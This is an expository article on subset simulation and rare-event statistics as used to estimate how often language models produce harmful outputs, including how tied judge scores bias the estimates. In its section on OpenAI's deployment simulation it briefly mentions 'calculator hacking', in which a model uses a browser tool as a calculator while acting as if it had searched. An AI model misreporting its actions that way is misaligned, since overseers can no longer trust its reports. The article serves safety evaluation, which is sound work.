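# Subset simulation with discrete or thresholded scores, and its use for estimating rare harmful outputs of AI systems

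## Why rare harmful outputs are hard to count

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. Reliability engineers use it to estimate how often a system fails, and since 2024 several research groups have used it to estimate how often language models produce harmful outputs. One widely used method is subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, which estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones.

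If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 100,000 queries, it will give about 10,000 harmful answers over a billion queries. A tester who reads 10,000 of its answers before release still has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones. Commercial services get through a billion queries quickly. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Much rarer failures also matter once models act as agents through software tools. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that with a billion users running agents at the same time, even a one-in-a-billion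 failure can happen many times.

### The cost of crude Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate the probability p of a harmful output is to draw N independent outputs, count the K harmful ones and report K/N. Statisticians call this crude Monte Carlo. Each output contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single output has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N of them has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. What matters for a small probability is the error relative to p, so divide the variance by p²:

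squared relative error = (1 − p)/(Np) ≈ 1/(Np)

Np is the expected number of harmful outputs, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs are found. A relative error of 10% requires 1/(Np) = 0.01, which means 100 expected harmful outputs and N = 100/p. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) gives the same rule. At p = 10⁻⁵, this means generating 10⁷ outputs and checking each one for harm. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs.

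When the probability p of a harmful output is far below 1/N, where N is the number of outputs sampled, most runs find no harmful outputs and estimate p as zero. With N = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁵, about nine runs in ten return zero, and the rest return at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the true value. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample mean that is almost always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A run with no harmful outputs still gives an upper bound on p of about 3/N with 95% confidence, but a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion outputs, all harmless.

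Researchers who test more efficient methods still have to sample this heavily at least once to get a reference value for comparison. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 samples from a small story-writing model to get a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for toxic continuations of one prompt. That estimate rests on 13 hits, so its relative error is about 28%. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) through very small transformers to get reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At the low end of that range, they could expect only about four hits. Sampling on this scale is feasible for a toy model but hardly for a large one, so reference values for large models tend to stop at much higher probabilities.

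### Scores, judges and atoms

Most methods that improve on counting need more information about an output than whether it was harmful. They give each output a score, which is higher when the output is closer to being harmful. A judge is the classifier, language model or rule that assigns the score or decides whether the output is harmful. A judge can be wrong, so even a perfect count of the outputs it labels harmful may differ from the number that are harmful. The target event is the rare event whose probability one wants, usually that the score S is at least a threshold q, which has probability p = P(S ≥ q).

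An atom is a single score value that has positive probability. A physical measurement such as the load on a beam typically has no atoms, because two independent draws practically never agree to the last decimal, but scores for text usually have them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The judge returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and an output counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Every value that occurs is an atom, so the target event consists of at most two atoms. A yes-or-no judge gives only two atoms, with nearly all the probability on "no". *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens (word fragments) in a response as a score for runaway responses. This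 score is a whole number, so it also has atoms, though probably many small ones.

Atoms, which are single scores with positive probability, don't affect crude Monte Carlo, because it uses only whether each output reached the threshold q, but they do affect methods that rank the outputs that fell short by how close they came.

In practice, an evaluator often has to work with whatever coarse scores the judge returns, because the ideal score is hard to compute or approximate. Yang and colleagues consider the ideal score for a yes-or-no event, such as whether an agent's tool calls together deleted important files. For a partial output, this score is the probability that the event will eventually occur, given the text so far. Computing it means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten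 tokens. Before the model has written anything, the ideal score equals p, so anyone who could compute it would not need an estimate. Training a second model to approximate the score requires examples of the event, and ordinary sampling produces only about one per 1/p outputs.

### Unbiased and consistent estimators

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated runs equals the true value at every sample size, whereas it is consistent if it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

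An estimator can be unbiased without being consistent. Suppose an estimator draws N outputs but uses only the first, returning 1 if that output is harmful and 0 if it is not. On average, the estimate equals p, the probability of a harmful output, but increasing N does not make it more accurate.

An estimator can also be consistent without being unbiased. If K of N sampled outputs are harmful, (K + ½)/(N + 1) is one such estimator of the probability p of a harmful output. When p = 10⁻⁵, its average is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for N = 10,000, which is six times too high, but within 1% of p for N = 10⁷.

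Crude Monte Carlo is both unbiased and consistent. So is the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues, which draws outputs from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then reweights them; they state its unbiasedness and its convergence separately. Neither property guarantees a good estimate at a practical sample size, as the run of 10,000 outputs above shows. But inconsistency is a more serious defect than bias in a safety estimate, because an evaluator who doubts the number can't rely on more samples to correct it, and they may only make the wrong number look more precise.

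### Two quantities called the harmful-output rate

"The model gives a harmful output once in 100,000 times" commonly means one of two things. Let r(x) be the probability that a random output to the prompt x is harmful. The statement can refer to the risk of a single prompt, which is r(x), where the only randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. It can also refer to the rate over a distribution of prompts, which is the average of r(x) over prompts drawn from that distribution.

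Two models can produce harmful answers at the same overall rate but differ in how that rate is spread across prompts. Suppose that in model A every prompt x has a probability r(x) = 10⁻⁵ of producing a harmful answer, while in model B one prompt in 100,000 always produces one and the others never do. Counting harmful answers to fresh random prompts gives the same rate for both. But sending any single prompt to model A 100,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, while repeating a prompt to model B never changes whether the answer is harmful.

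Published estimates differ in which of these they target. Wu and Hilton draw the input at random and let the model pick its single most likely next token, so r(x) is always 0 or 1 and the probability is simply a share of inputs. Eshra and colleagues also draw prompts at random and decode deterministically, with full responses; they present their probabilities as controlled reference measures, which do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate r(x). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)

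, draws the same line between random inputs with deterministic decoding and random completions of a fixed prompt.

Angell and colleagues found a large gap between the two readings when they tested real models on StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of the 313 requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on single answers can differ over repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings can change r(x) by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a deployment, where people phrase the same request in many ways.

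### What direct counting achieves at OpenAI's scale

The largest published direct-counting study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader built on GPT-5 then labels that reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because both the prompt and the output vary, the share of flagged replies estimates a rate over deployment traffic.

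Forecasting rates by simulating deployment works fairly well for behaviours that are merely uncommon. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviour and deployment, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The realised rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 per 100,000 replies to 322 per 100,000 for presenting made-up facts as true. Some errors were much larger. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 1.7 per 100,000, but the realised rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of that gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have removed.

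At lower rates, sample size limits what can be measured. OpenAI says the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues calculated a stricter threshold in advance for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% overall chance of missing one. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, or about 20 expected occurrences. That rate is nearly three times the rate of the model in the opening example.

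A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the 100/p rule, measuring its rate to within 10% would take a billion conversations. One proposal is to oversample the conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and correct for this afterwards, which is a step from counting towards rare-event estimation.

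### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* without sampling the tail. They use r(x), the probability that query x produces a harmful output, which they call the query's elicitation probability. It can take any value between 0 and 1, even though each output is classed only as harmful or not. Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest r(x). A test set of 1,000 queries will probably not contain the worst query in a deployment of 100,000, so they forecast how high r(x) will be for that query.

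The forecast begins by converting each elicitation probability into ψ = −log(−log r(x)), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives reasons to expect that far enough into the tail the share of queries above a value ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest values in the test set. They then set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ to forecast the worst of n queries, and convert the result back into a probability.

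In a test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a release needs more scrutiny, but imprecise as a measurement. The forecast extends a line fitted to ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and it was checked only for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, which can be computed directly from a model's token probabilities. Estimating r(x) for harmful answers in general requires repeated sampling, which again takes many samples when those answers are rare. More fundamentally, the forecast assumes the shape of the tail, since nobody has drawn a sample from the region it describes.

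Subset simulation samples rare outcomes by moving a population of outcomes through rising thresholds of the score. The usual theory assumes that the score has a continuous distribution. Walter observes that this assumption fails when the score has threshold effects or the underlying variables are discrete, and that the estimator is then not consistent. Text is discrete, and judges commonly sort it into two or five grades. What happens to the method, and to estimates of harmful outputs based on it, when the score takes only a few values?

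## How subset simulation works when the score is continuous

Splitting comes from nuclear physics, where researchers used it to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Most simulated particles stop early, so a plain simulation uses nearly all its computation on particles that never get near the far side. In 1951 Kahn and Harris described a method that replaces each particle entering a more important region with two copies, each carrying half its weight. The total weight stays the same, but more of the computation goes to particles that may get through.

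In *Multilevel splitting for estimating rare event probabilities* (1999), Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues worked out how many copies of each path to make. If one path in ten reaches the next threshold, each path should split into about ten, so that on average one copy gets there. With more copies, the number of paths grows exponentially, and with fewer, the method loses its advantage over plain simulation.

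Au and Beck developed a version for structural reliability and named it subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). They did not connect it with splitting, which is why specialists in rare events overlooked it, according to Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011). Cérou and Guyader started from splitting in *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation* (2007) and arrived at a very similar algorithm, which chooses its thresholds during the run.

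### A small probability as a product

Suppose that the score S is continuous, so it has no atoms. Choose intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ, all below the target q. An outcome that reaches q has also passed every level on the way, so

p = P(S > L₁) × P(S > L₂ | S > L₁) × … × P(S ≥ q | S > Lₘ)

Five factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁵, and a thousand samples are enough to measure a probability of 0.1 to within about 9.5%.

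The product formula holds for any score. Continuity matters when choosing levels because it guarantees that any desired factor, such as exactly 0.1, has a level that produces it. It also makes "above the level" and "at or above the level" equally probable, so using either gives the same answer.

For a given number of levels, the error is smallest when all the factors are equal. Nobody knows in advance which levels make them equal, so the algorithm estimates those levels as it runs.

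### The algorithm

The analyst chooses a population size N and a level probability p0, the share of samples to keep at each level. Au and Beck suggested p0 = 0.1.

1. Draw N independent outcomes and score each one.
2. Rank them and set the level just below the Np0-th highest score. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, put it midway between that score and the next one down.
3. Keep the Np0 samples above the level and discard the rest.
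4. Starting from the survivors, use the conditional sampler to draw new outcomes above the level until there are N samples again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least Np0 of the samples reach q.
6. If the run set m levels and n of the final N samples reach q, report p0ᵐ × n/N.

Step 2 relies on the score being continuous. Independent draws from a continuous distribution never share a score, so the level can always be placed between two scores with exactly Np0 samples above it. After the refill, every sample lies above the old level, so each level is higher than the last.

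Continuity also makes the reported number converge to p. As N grows, the first level converges to the score that an outcome exceeds with probability exactly p0, the second to the score exceeded with probability p0², and so on up to the last level, where the probability is p0ᵐ. The final fraction n/N then converges to p/p0ᵐ, so the estimate p0ᵐ × n/N converges to p. Cérou and Guyader proved this in 2007 for a one-dimensional random process whose maximum has a continuous distribution, a case in which exact draws above a level are possible. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) extended the result to samples from a Markov chain, under an assumption slightly stronger than continuity, that the score has a density that is continuous and positive at each level.

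### Drawing new samples above a level

The conditional sampler in step 4 has to draw outcomes from their original distribution, restricted to scores above the current level L. Subset simulation does this by modifying the survivors with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each outcome is a random variation on the one before. Drawing fresh outcomes and discarding those that score too low would waste 9,999 of every 10,000 draws at the fourth level of the example.

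Take the simplest possible case, in which the outcome x is a standard normal number and the score is x itself. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, uses the following step for normal variables, with σ = 0.3:

1. Draw a standard normal number w and propose x′ = (x + σw)/√(1 + σ²).
2. If S(x′) > L, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x and count x a second time.

With p0 = 0.1, the first level is close to L = 1.28. Suppose a survivor is at x = 1.50. If w = 0.4, the proposal is 1.55, which is above the level, so the chain moves there. If w = −1, the proposal is 1.15, which is below the level, so the chain stays at 1.50 and the population now contains that value twice.

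Dividing by √(1 + σ²) stops the proposals from spreading out, so if x is standard normal, x′ is too. The proposal is also reversible, which means that under the standard normal distribution, starting at x and moving to x′ is exactly as probable as the reverse. Rejecting every move that would end below L preserves this balance among the outcomes above L. A population that has the right distribution above L therefore keeps it after the step.

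For an outcome with some other density f, the Metropolis algorithm does the same job. It proposes a symmetric random change and accepts it with probability

min(1, f(x′)/f(x)) if S(x′) > L, and 0 otherwise

The first part of this rule preserves the original distribution, and the condition on the score restricts it to the region above the level. When an outcome consists of many variables, changing them all at once makes the ratio f(x′)/f(x) tiny, so the chain hardly moves. Au and Beck therefore accept or reject the change to each variable separately, then check the score of the whole outcome. Neither version needs a continuous score, so both are valid when the score has atoms, as long as they use the same inequality as the rest of the algorithm.

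Markov chains usually need a warm-up period before their output has the right distribution. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues explain in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (2015) that subset simulation avoids this because the survivors that start the chains already have the distribution the chains are meant to produce. However, the new samples resemble their starting points, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. Very small steps produce near-copies, while very large steps mostly land below the level and are rejected, so the chain repeats its current sample. Beck and Zuev suggest tuning the step size so that the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of its proposals.

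Exact copies of a sample have tied scores even when the score is continuous. Cérou and Guyader (2014) break these ties at random by attaching an independent uniform number to each sample. They also show that the ties are too few to matter, because the largest group of samples with the same score typically grows no faster than a power of log N. That group's share of the population therefore shrinks much faster than the sampling error, which is of order 1/√N. By contrast, an atom's share of the samples does not shrink as N grows.

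Even with a continuous score, a run can go wrong if the score leads the samples away from the target. Suppose that almost all outcomes above the first level belong to a group whose scores never reach q, while one in 10,000 belongs to a group whose scores can. A population of 1,000 will probably contain none of the second group, and the chain's small steps may never cross from one group to the other. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* mentions published counterexamples in which the shape of the failure region makes the method fail in this way. A large enough population will include both groups, but the analyst may get no warning that the current one is too small.

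### A worked example

This example uses p = 10⁻⁵, p0 = 0.1 and N = 1,000, with the same standard normal score as before, so the target is q = 4.26. We measure computational work by the number of calls, where one call means producing one outcome and scoring it.

The first population takes 1,000 calls. The level lands near 1.28 and 100 samples survive. Each survivor starts a chain that adds nine new outcomes, which takes 900 calls and brings the population back to 1,000. The next three levels land near 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 and also cost 900 calls each. The total is

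1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 calls

Of the 1,000 samples above 3.72, about 100 reach 4.26, and the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 100/1,000 = 10⁻⁵. If only 93 reach it, the stopping condition is not met, so the algorithm sets a fifth level just below q and makes another 900 calls. About half of all runs need this fifth level, because p is an exact power of p0 here. The estimate changes little, since the extra factor of 0.1 is multiplied by a final fraction close to 1.

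If every conditional draw were independent, each of the five factors would have a squared relative error of (1 − p0)/(Np0) = 0.009. The five together give 0.045, or a relative error of about 21%. Real chains do worse because their samples are correlated. Beck and Zuev give the approximation

squared relative error ≈ (1 + γ) × (1 − p0)/(p0 × calls) × (log p/log p0)²

where γ measures the correlation and is about 3 for a well-tuned chain. With 4,600 calls, the relative error comes to about 44%.

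That is a rough estimate, but crude Monte Carlo with 4,600 samples would find no rare outcome in about 95% of runs. It would need about 510,000 samples to match the 44% relative error. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 90,000 calls with subset simulation and ten million with crude Monte Carlo. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer, because subset simulation's squared relative error depends on the logarithm of p, while crude Monte Carlo's grows like 1/p.

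### Three ways of recording the factors

The steps above record p0 for every intermediate level. Analysts also use two other rules. All three are sound for a continuous score, but tied scores affect them differently.

Under rule (a), which Au and Beck follow, the analyst writes down p0 at every level without counting the survivors, because the analyst chose each level to leave a share p0 of the samples above it.

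Rule (b) is to count the samples above each level and record the fraction. Splitting with preset levels has to work this way, since nobody knows beforehand how many samples will pass. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for rare-event simulation*, explain that the product of these fractions is then an unbiased estimate of p. An idea from Kahn and Harris shows why. Each of the N initial samples gets a weight of 1/N, and whenever a sample splits, its weight is divided equally among its copies. Splitting never changes the total weight, so the weight that reaches the target is on average p, whether or not the score is continuous. The drawback is that someone has to choose the levels, and if one is so high that no sample passes it, the run ends in extinction and the estimate is zero.

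The algorithm can also count survivors while choosing the levels during the run. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a version that redraws every sample at or below the new level, however many there are, and remains unbiased.

When the score is continuous and the levels are sample quantiles, counting the survivors gives the same answer as writing down p0. Np0 of the N samples lie above the level, except occasionally when copied samples tie at the level, so the counted fraction is p0.

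Rule (c) discards only the lowest-scoring sample at each step, replaces it with a new one that scores higher, and continues until all N samples have reached the target. If this takes M steps, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ. Guyader and colleagues proposed this method, also called the last particle algorithm. It resembles rule (a) with p0 = 1 − 1/N, since each step keeps N − 1 of the N samples.

### The small bias of rule (a)

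Recording p0 as the probability of passing a level can introduce a small bias. Let U be the true probability that an outcome passes a level the algorithm has just set. Because the algorithm sets the level from a finite sample, U is slightly above p0 in some runs and slightly below it in others. The rest of the run estimates the probability of reaching q from that level. For the first level, that probability is p/U, so multiplying it by the recorded p0 gives p × p0/U instead of p.

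These errors do not quite cancel. If U is 10% below p0, the estimate is 1.11 times the true value, and if U is 10% above p0, it is 0.91 times the true value. These factors average 1.01. With N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, U typically differs from p0 by about 10%, so each level adds roughly 1% to the average estimate.

The size of the bias depends on where the level is placed between the highest discarded score and the lowest surviving one. If the conditional draws are exact and independent, a level at the lowest surviving score adds a relative bias of 1/(Np0 − 1), which in the worked example is about 1% for each level and 4% for all four. The midpoint, which Beck and Zuev use, adds about half as much. If the level is at the highest discarded score, U is on average slightly larger than p0, by just enough to remove the bias. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel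 Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the estimate is then unbiased, however many samples the algorithm discards at each step.

Markov chains add a second source of bias. The survivors that determine one level also start the chains for the next, so errors in successive factors are correlated. According to Papaioannou and colleagues, the bias from both sources shrinks as 1/N and is negligible compared with the random error.

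In the worked example, the bias from placing the level shrinks faster than the random error as N grows. With N = 1,000, the bias is at most 4% and the random error is 21% or more. With N = 100,000, the bias falls to 0.04% and the random error, for independent draws, to about 2%. So rule (a) is biased but consistent when the score is continuous. Atoms, however, can cause an error that stays the same size however large N becomes.

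### Why the number of moves is Poisson

Rule (c) has an exact theory, which is easiest to see by following a single sample, called a walker. The walker starts at a random outcome, and each move replaces its current outcome with a fresh draw from the outcomes that score higher. It stops once its score is at least q.

Let R be the probability that a random outcome scores higher than the walker does now. Before the first draw, R is 1. When the score is continuous, each draw multiplies R by a random number that is uniform between 0 and 1, because each draw is equally likely to fall in the top 10% of the outcomes still available, in the next 10%, and so on. If many outcomes shared one score, they would all have the same rank, and the multiplier could not be uniform.

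The walker reaches the target when R falls to p or below, which means −log R has to rise from 0 to at least −log p. The negative logarithm of a uniform number has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so −log R increases in independent exponential steps. Points separated by such steps form a Poisson process with rate 1, so the number of them between 0 and −log p has a Poisson distribution with mean −log p. The walker makes one move from each of these points, because each is short of the target, so the number of moves has the same distribution.

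As a check, the walker needs no moves if its first draw already reaches the target, which happens with probability p. A Poisson variable with mean −log p also equals zero with probability exp(log p) = p.

For p = 10⁻⁵ the mean is 11.5, so a walker needs about a dozen draws to reach an event that independent sampling would find once in 100,000 attempts.

If the conditional draws are exact, the N walkers do not affect one another, and always moving the lowest one merely fixes the order of the moves. The total M is therefore Poisson with mean λ = −N log p. For a Poisson variable, the average of aᴹ is exp(λ(a − 1)). Setting a = 1 − 1/N gives

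average of (1 − 1/N)ᴹ = exp(−λ/N) = p

so the estimate is unbiased for every N. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives an average square of p² × p^(−1/N), and subtracting p² leaves the variance

p²(p^(−1/N) − 1) ≈ p² × (−log p)/N

Walter notes that no other unbiased estimator based on the N counts has a smaller variance. With N = 1,000, the relative error is 10.8% for p = 10⁻⁵ and only 15.3% for p = 10⁻¹⁰.

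The Poisson distribution also gives a confidence interval from a single run. Guyader and colleagues derive an approximate 95% interval whose endpoints are the estimate p̂ divided by and multiplied by exp(2√(−log p̂/N)). For an estimate of 10⁻⁵ from 1,000 walkers, the interval is about 0.81 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

Moving one sample at a time does not always take fewer calls to reach the same accuracy. With 10,000 calls and exact conditional draws, the relative error at p = 10⁻⁵ would be about 14% for rule (a) with p0 = 0.1 and about 12% for rule (c). Rule (a) with p0 = 0.75 would also give about 12%, so most of the reduction in error comes from keeping more samples at each level.

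With a Markov chain, however, rule (c) can need more calls than rule (a). The theory of rule (c) requires each new sample to be almost independent of its starting point, so Walter runs the chain for 20 steps per move. With 1,000 walkers, the roughly 11,500 moves then take about 230,000 calls. By Beck and Zuev's approximation, rule (a) with p0 = 0.1 would reach the same 10.8% error with about 78,000. Twenty steps is customary, and a chain that became almost independent of its starting point sooner would need fewer. Rule (c) is also easy to run in parallel, because separate groups of walkers can run at the same time and the analyst only has to add up their moves. Walter recommends at least ten walkers in each group, so that a walker about to move can start its chain from another walker's position.

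Bréhier and colleagues point out that the score has to be continuous only below the target q. Samples have to move past any atom below q, but once a sample reaches q, its exact score no longer matters, so an atom at q or higher causes no problems.

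## What tied scores do to the standard estimators

With a continuous score, it makes no difference whether a sample has to score above a level or at least equal to it. At an atom d, the two probabilities differ by P(S = d). The survival ratio expresses this gap as a proportion:

Δ = P(S > d) / P(S ≥ d)

If Δ = 0.2, then 20% of the outcomes that score at least d score higher, and the other 80% tie at d.

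Atoms cause trouble when the algorithm sets a level, because it needs a level that a share p0 of the current samples reaches. Suppose that p0 = 0.1, 30% of the samples score at least 1, and 6% score above 1. No level keeps exactly 10% of the samples, because raising the level past 1 cuts the share from 30% to 6%. Among 1,000 samples, the 100th highest score is 1, and about 240 samples tie at that value. The analyst can keep every sample that scores at least 1, which is too many, or only those that score above 1, which is too few.

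Rule (a) records p0 whether levels are defined by "at least" or "strictly above". With "at least", a share of p0 or more passes, so the recorded factor is too small whenever the level falls on an atom. With "strictly above", a share of p0 or less passes, and the recorded factor is too large. The errors at successive levels go in the same direction, so they compound when the factors are multiplied.

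Which error an analyst gets can depend on whether the code defines a level as scores "at least" or "strictly above" a threshold, a choice that has no effect when scores are continuous. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022), in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, write out the standard algorithm with "at least" levels. Beck and Zuev's midpoint rule gives "strictly above" levels, because the midpoint between two tied scores is the tied score itself, and only samples with higher scores are above it.

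### A score with five grades

Suppose that outcomes get a grade from 0 to 4 and the target event is grade 4. Of all outcomes, 30% reach grade 1, and at each grade from there on 20% go on to the next. The true probability of grade 4 is

p = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0024

Take N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, and assume that the conditional sampler is perfect.

With "at least" levels, about 300 of the first 1,000 samples score at least 1 and about 60 score at least 2. The 100th highest score is therefore 1, and the first level is "at least 1". After the refill, about 200 samples score at least 2 and about 40 score at least 3, so the second level is "at least 2", and the third is likewise "at least 3". In the last population, about 200 samples score 4, which is more than the 100 needed, so the run stops. Its estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002, which is 12 times too low.

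With "strictly above" levels, the 100th highest score is again 1, but only the samples that score above 1, about 60 of them, are kept. All samples in the next population score at least 2, about 200 score at least 3, and about 40 score 4. The 100th highest score is now 3, so only the 40 samples that score 4 are kept. After the refill every sample scores 4, and the estimate is 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, about four times too high.

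| Levels | Step | True share that passes | Factor under rule (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least | Reach grade 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| At least | From grade 1 to grade 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| At least | From grade 2 to grade 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| At least | From grade 3 to grade 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 (counted) |
| At least | **Product** | **0.0024** | **0.0002** |
| Strictly above | Score above 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Strictly above | From grade 2 or more to above 3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
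| Strictly above | Already at grade 4 | 1 | 1 (counted) |
| Strictly above | **Product** | **0.0024** | **0.01** |

Taking more samples does not fix the error, because the levels become more certain to land on the same grades as N grows. The two estimates converge to 0.0002 and 0.01, so both versions of rule (a) are inconsistent. Rule (a) still records 0.1 for the first level, although the share of samples that passes it converges to 0.3 or 0.06 rather than to p0 as it would with a continuous score.

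Repeating the run doesn't reveal the problem either. With "at least" levels, only the last factor varies between runs, so the estimates typically differ from 0.0002 by about 6% when N = 1,000 and by 0.6% when N = 100,000. With "strictly above" levels, nearly every run returns exactly 0.01.

Changing p0 is more revealing, because a consistent estimator converges to the same number for every p0. With p0 = 0.05, the "at least" version converges to 0.0005 instead of 0.0002. But getting the same result for different values of p0 is only weak evidence of consistency, since the "strictly above" version still converges to 0.01 with p0 = 0.05.

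Ties also complicate the choice of samples that start the next set of chains. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), choosing the levels as sample quantiles guarantees that the starting samples follow the right conditional distribution and that the estimated factor equals p0. In the five-grade example, about 300 samples pass the first "at least" level. If the analyst keeps them all, they have the right distribution but make up 30% of the population instead of 10%. If the analyst keeps the first 100 from a ranked list, the fraction kept matches p0, but about 60 of those 100 score 2 or more, compared with only 20% of the outcomes above the level. The chains then start from the wrong distribution and need a warm-up period. Picking 100 of the 300 at random gives the right starting distribution, but the true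 factor is still 0.3.

An atom distorts rule (a) only if a level lands on it. Suppose 60% of outcomes score exactly zero and the rest have a continuous distribution. With p0 = 0.1, the first level lies well above zero, and rule (a) is as accurate as it is without the atom. A score with only a few grades has no continuous part, so every level lands on an atom.

Botev and Kroese (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting*, warn that with discrete scores the sample quantile may not be unique, so the share of samples that pass a level may differ from the chosen share. In one example, they estimate the probability p that a random ordering of the numbers 1 to 32 reaches the maximum score, where the score is the sum of each number times its position. Only one ordering reaches the maximum, so p = 1/32!, or about 3.8 × 10⁻³⁶.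 They aimed for a share of 0.01 at each level and counted the samples that actually passed. The shares ranged from 0.008 to 0.11, and their product was 3.64 × 10⁻³⁶. If they had recorded 0.01 at each of the 19 intermediate levels, their estimate would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰, some 12,000 times too low.

Rule (a) remains in standard use. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), for example, still gives it as the subset simulation estimate.

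### When the level stops rising

In a variant of the five-grade example, only 5% of the outcomes that reach grade 3 go on to grade 4, so the true probability falls to 0.0006. With "at least" levels, the run reaches "at least 3" as before, but only about 50 of the 1,000 samples there have grade 4. The 100th highest score is 3, so the new level is "at least 3" again. The refill produces another population with the same distribution, so the level stays at "at least 3" and the run stalls.

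In general, an "at least" level cannot get past an atom whose survival ratio Δ is below p0, except by luck. For N = 1,000 and independent draws, the chance that 100 or more samples have grade 4 is roughly one in ten billion per round. For N = 100, only ten such samples are needed, and the chance is about 3% per round, so the run gets past the atom after about 35 rounds on average. But rule (a) multiplies the estimate by another 0.1 in each round, so a small run that gets past the atom can give an estimate that is far too low. With 35 extra factors, the estimate is 10³⁵ times smaller.

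Chan and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a test with seven possible scores and a true probability of 10⁻⁵. They ran standard subset simulation 1,000 times with N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1. In one case, four of the survival ratios were exactly 0.1, so a level was about as likely to land on the same atom again as to move on. The average estimate was 97.8% too low. A calculation that assumes perfect conditional draws gives a similar average, about 95% too low, with only about 4% of runs avoiding every extra factor of 0.1. In the other case, only one in 600 of the outcomes that reached a certain score went beyond it. A population of 1,000 has one or two such samples, far fewer than the 100 needed, so the algorithm looped endlessly.

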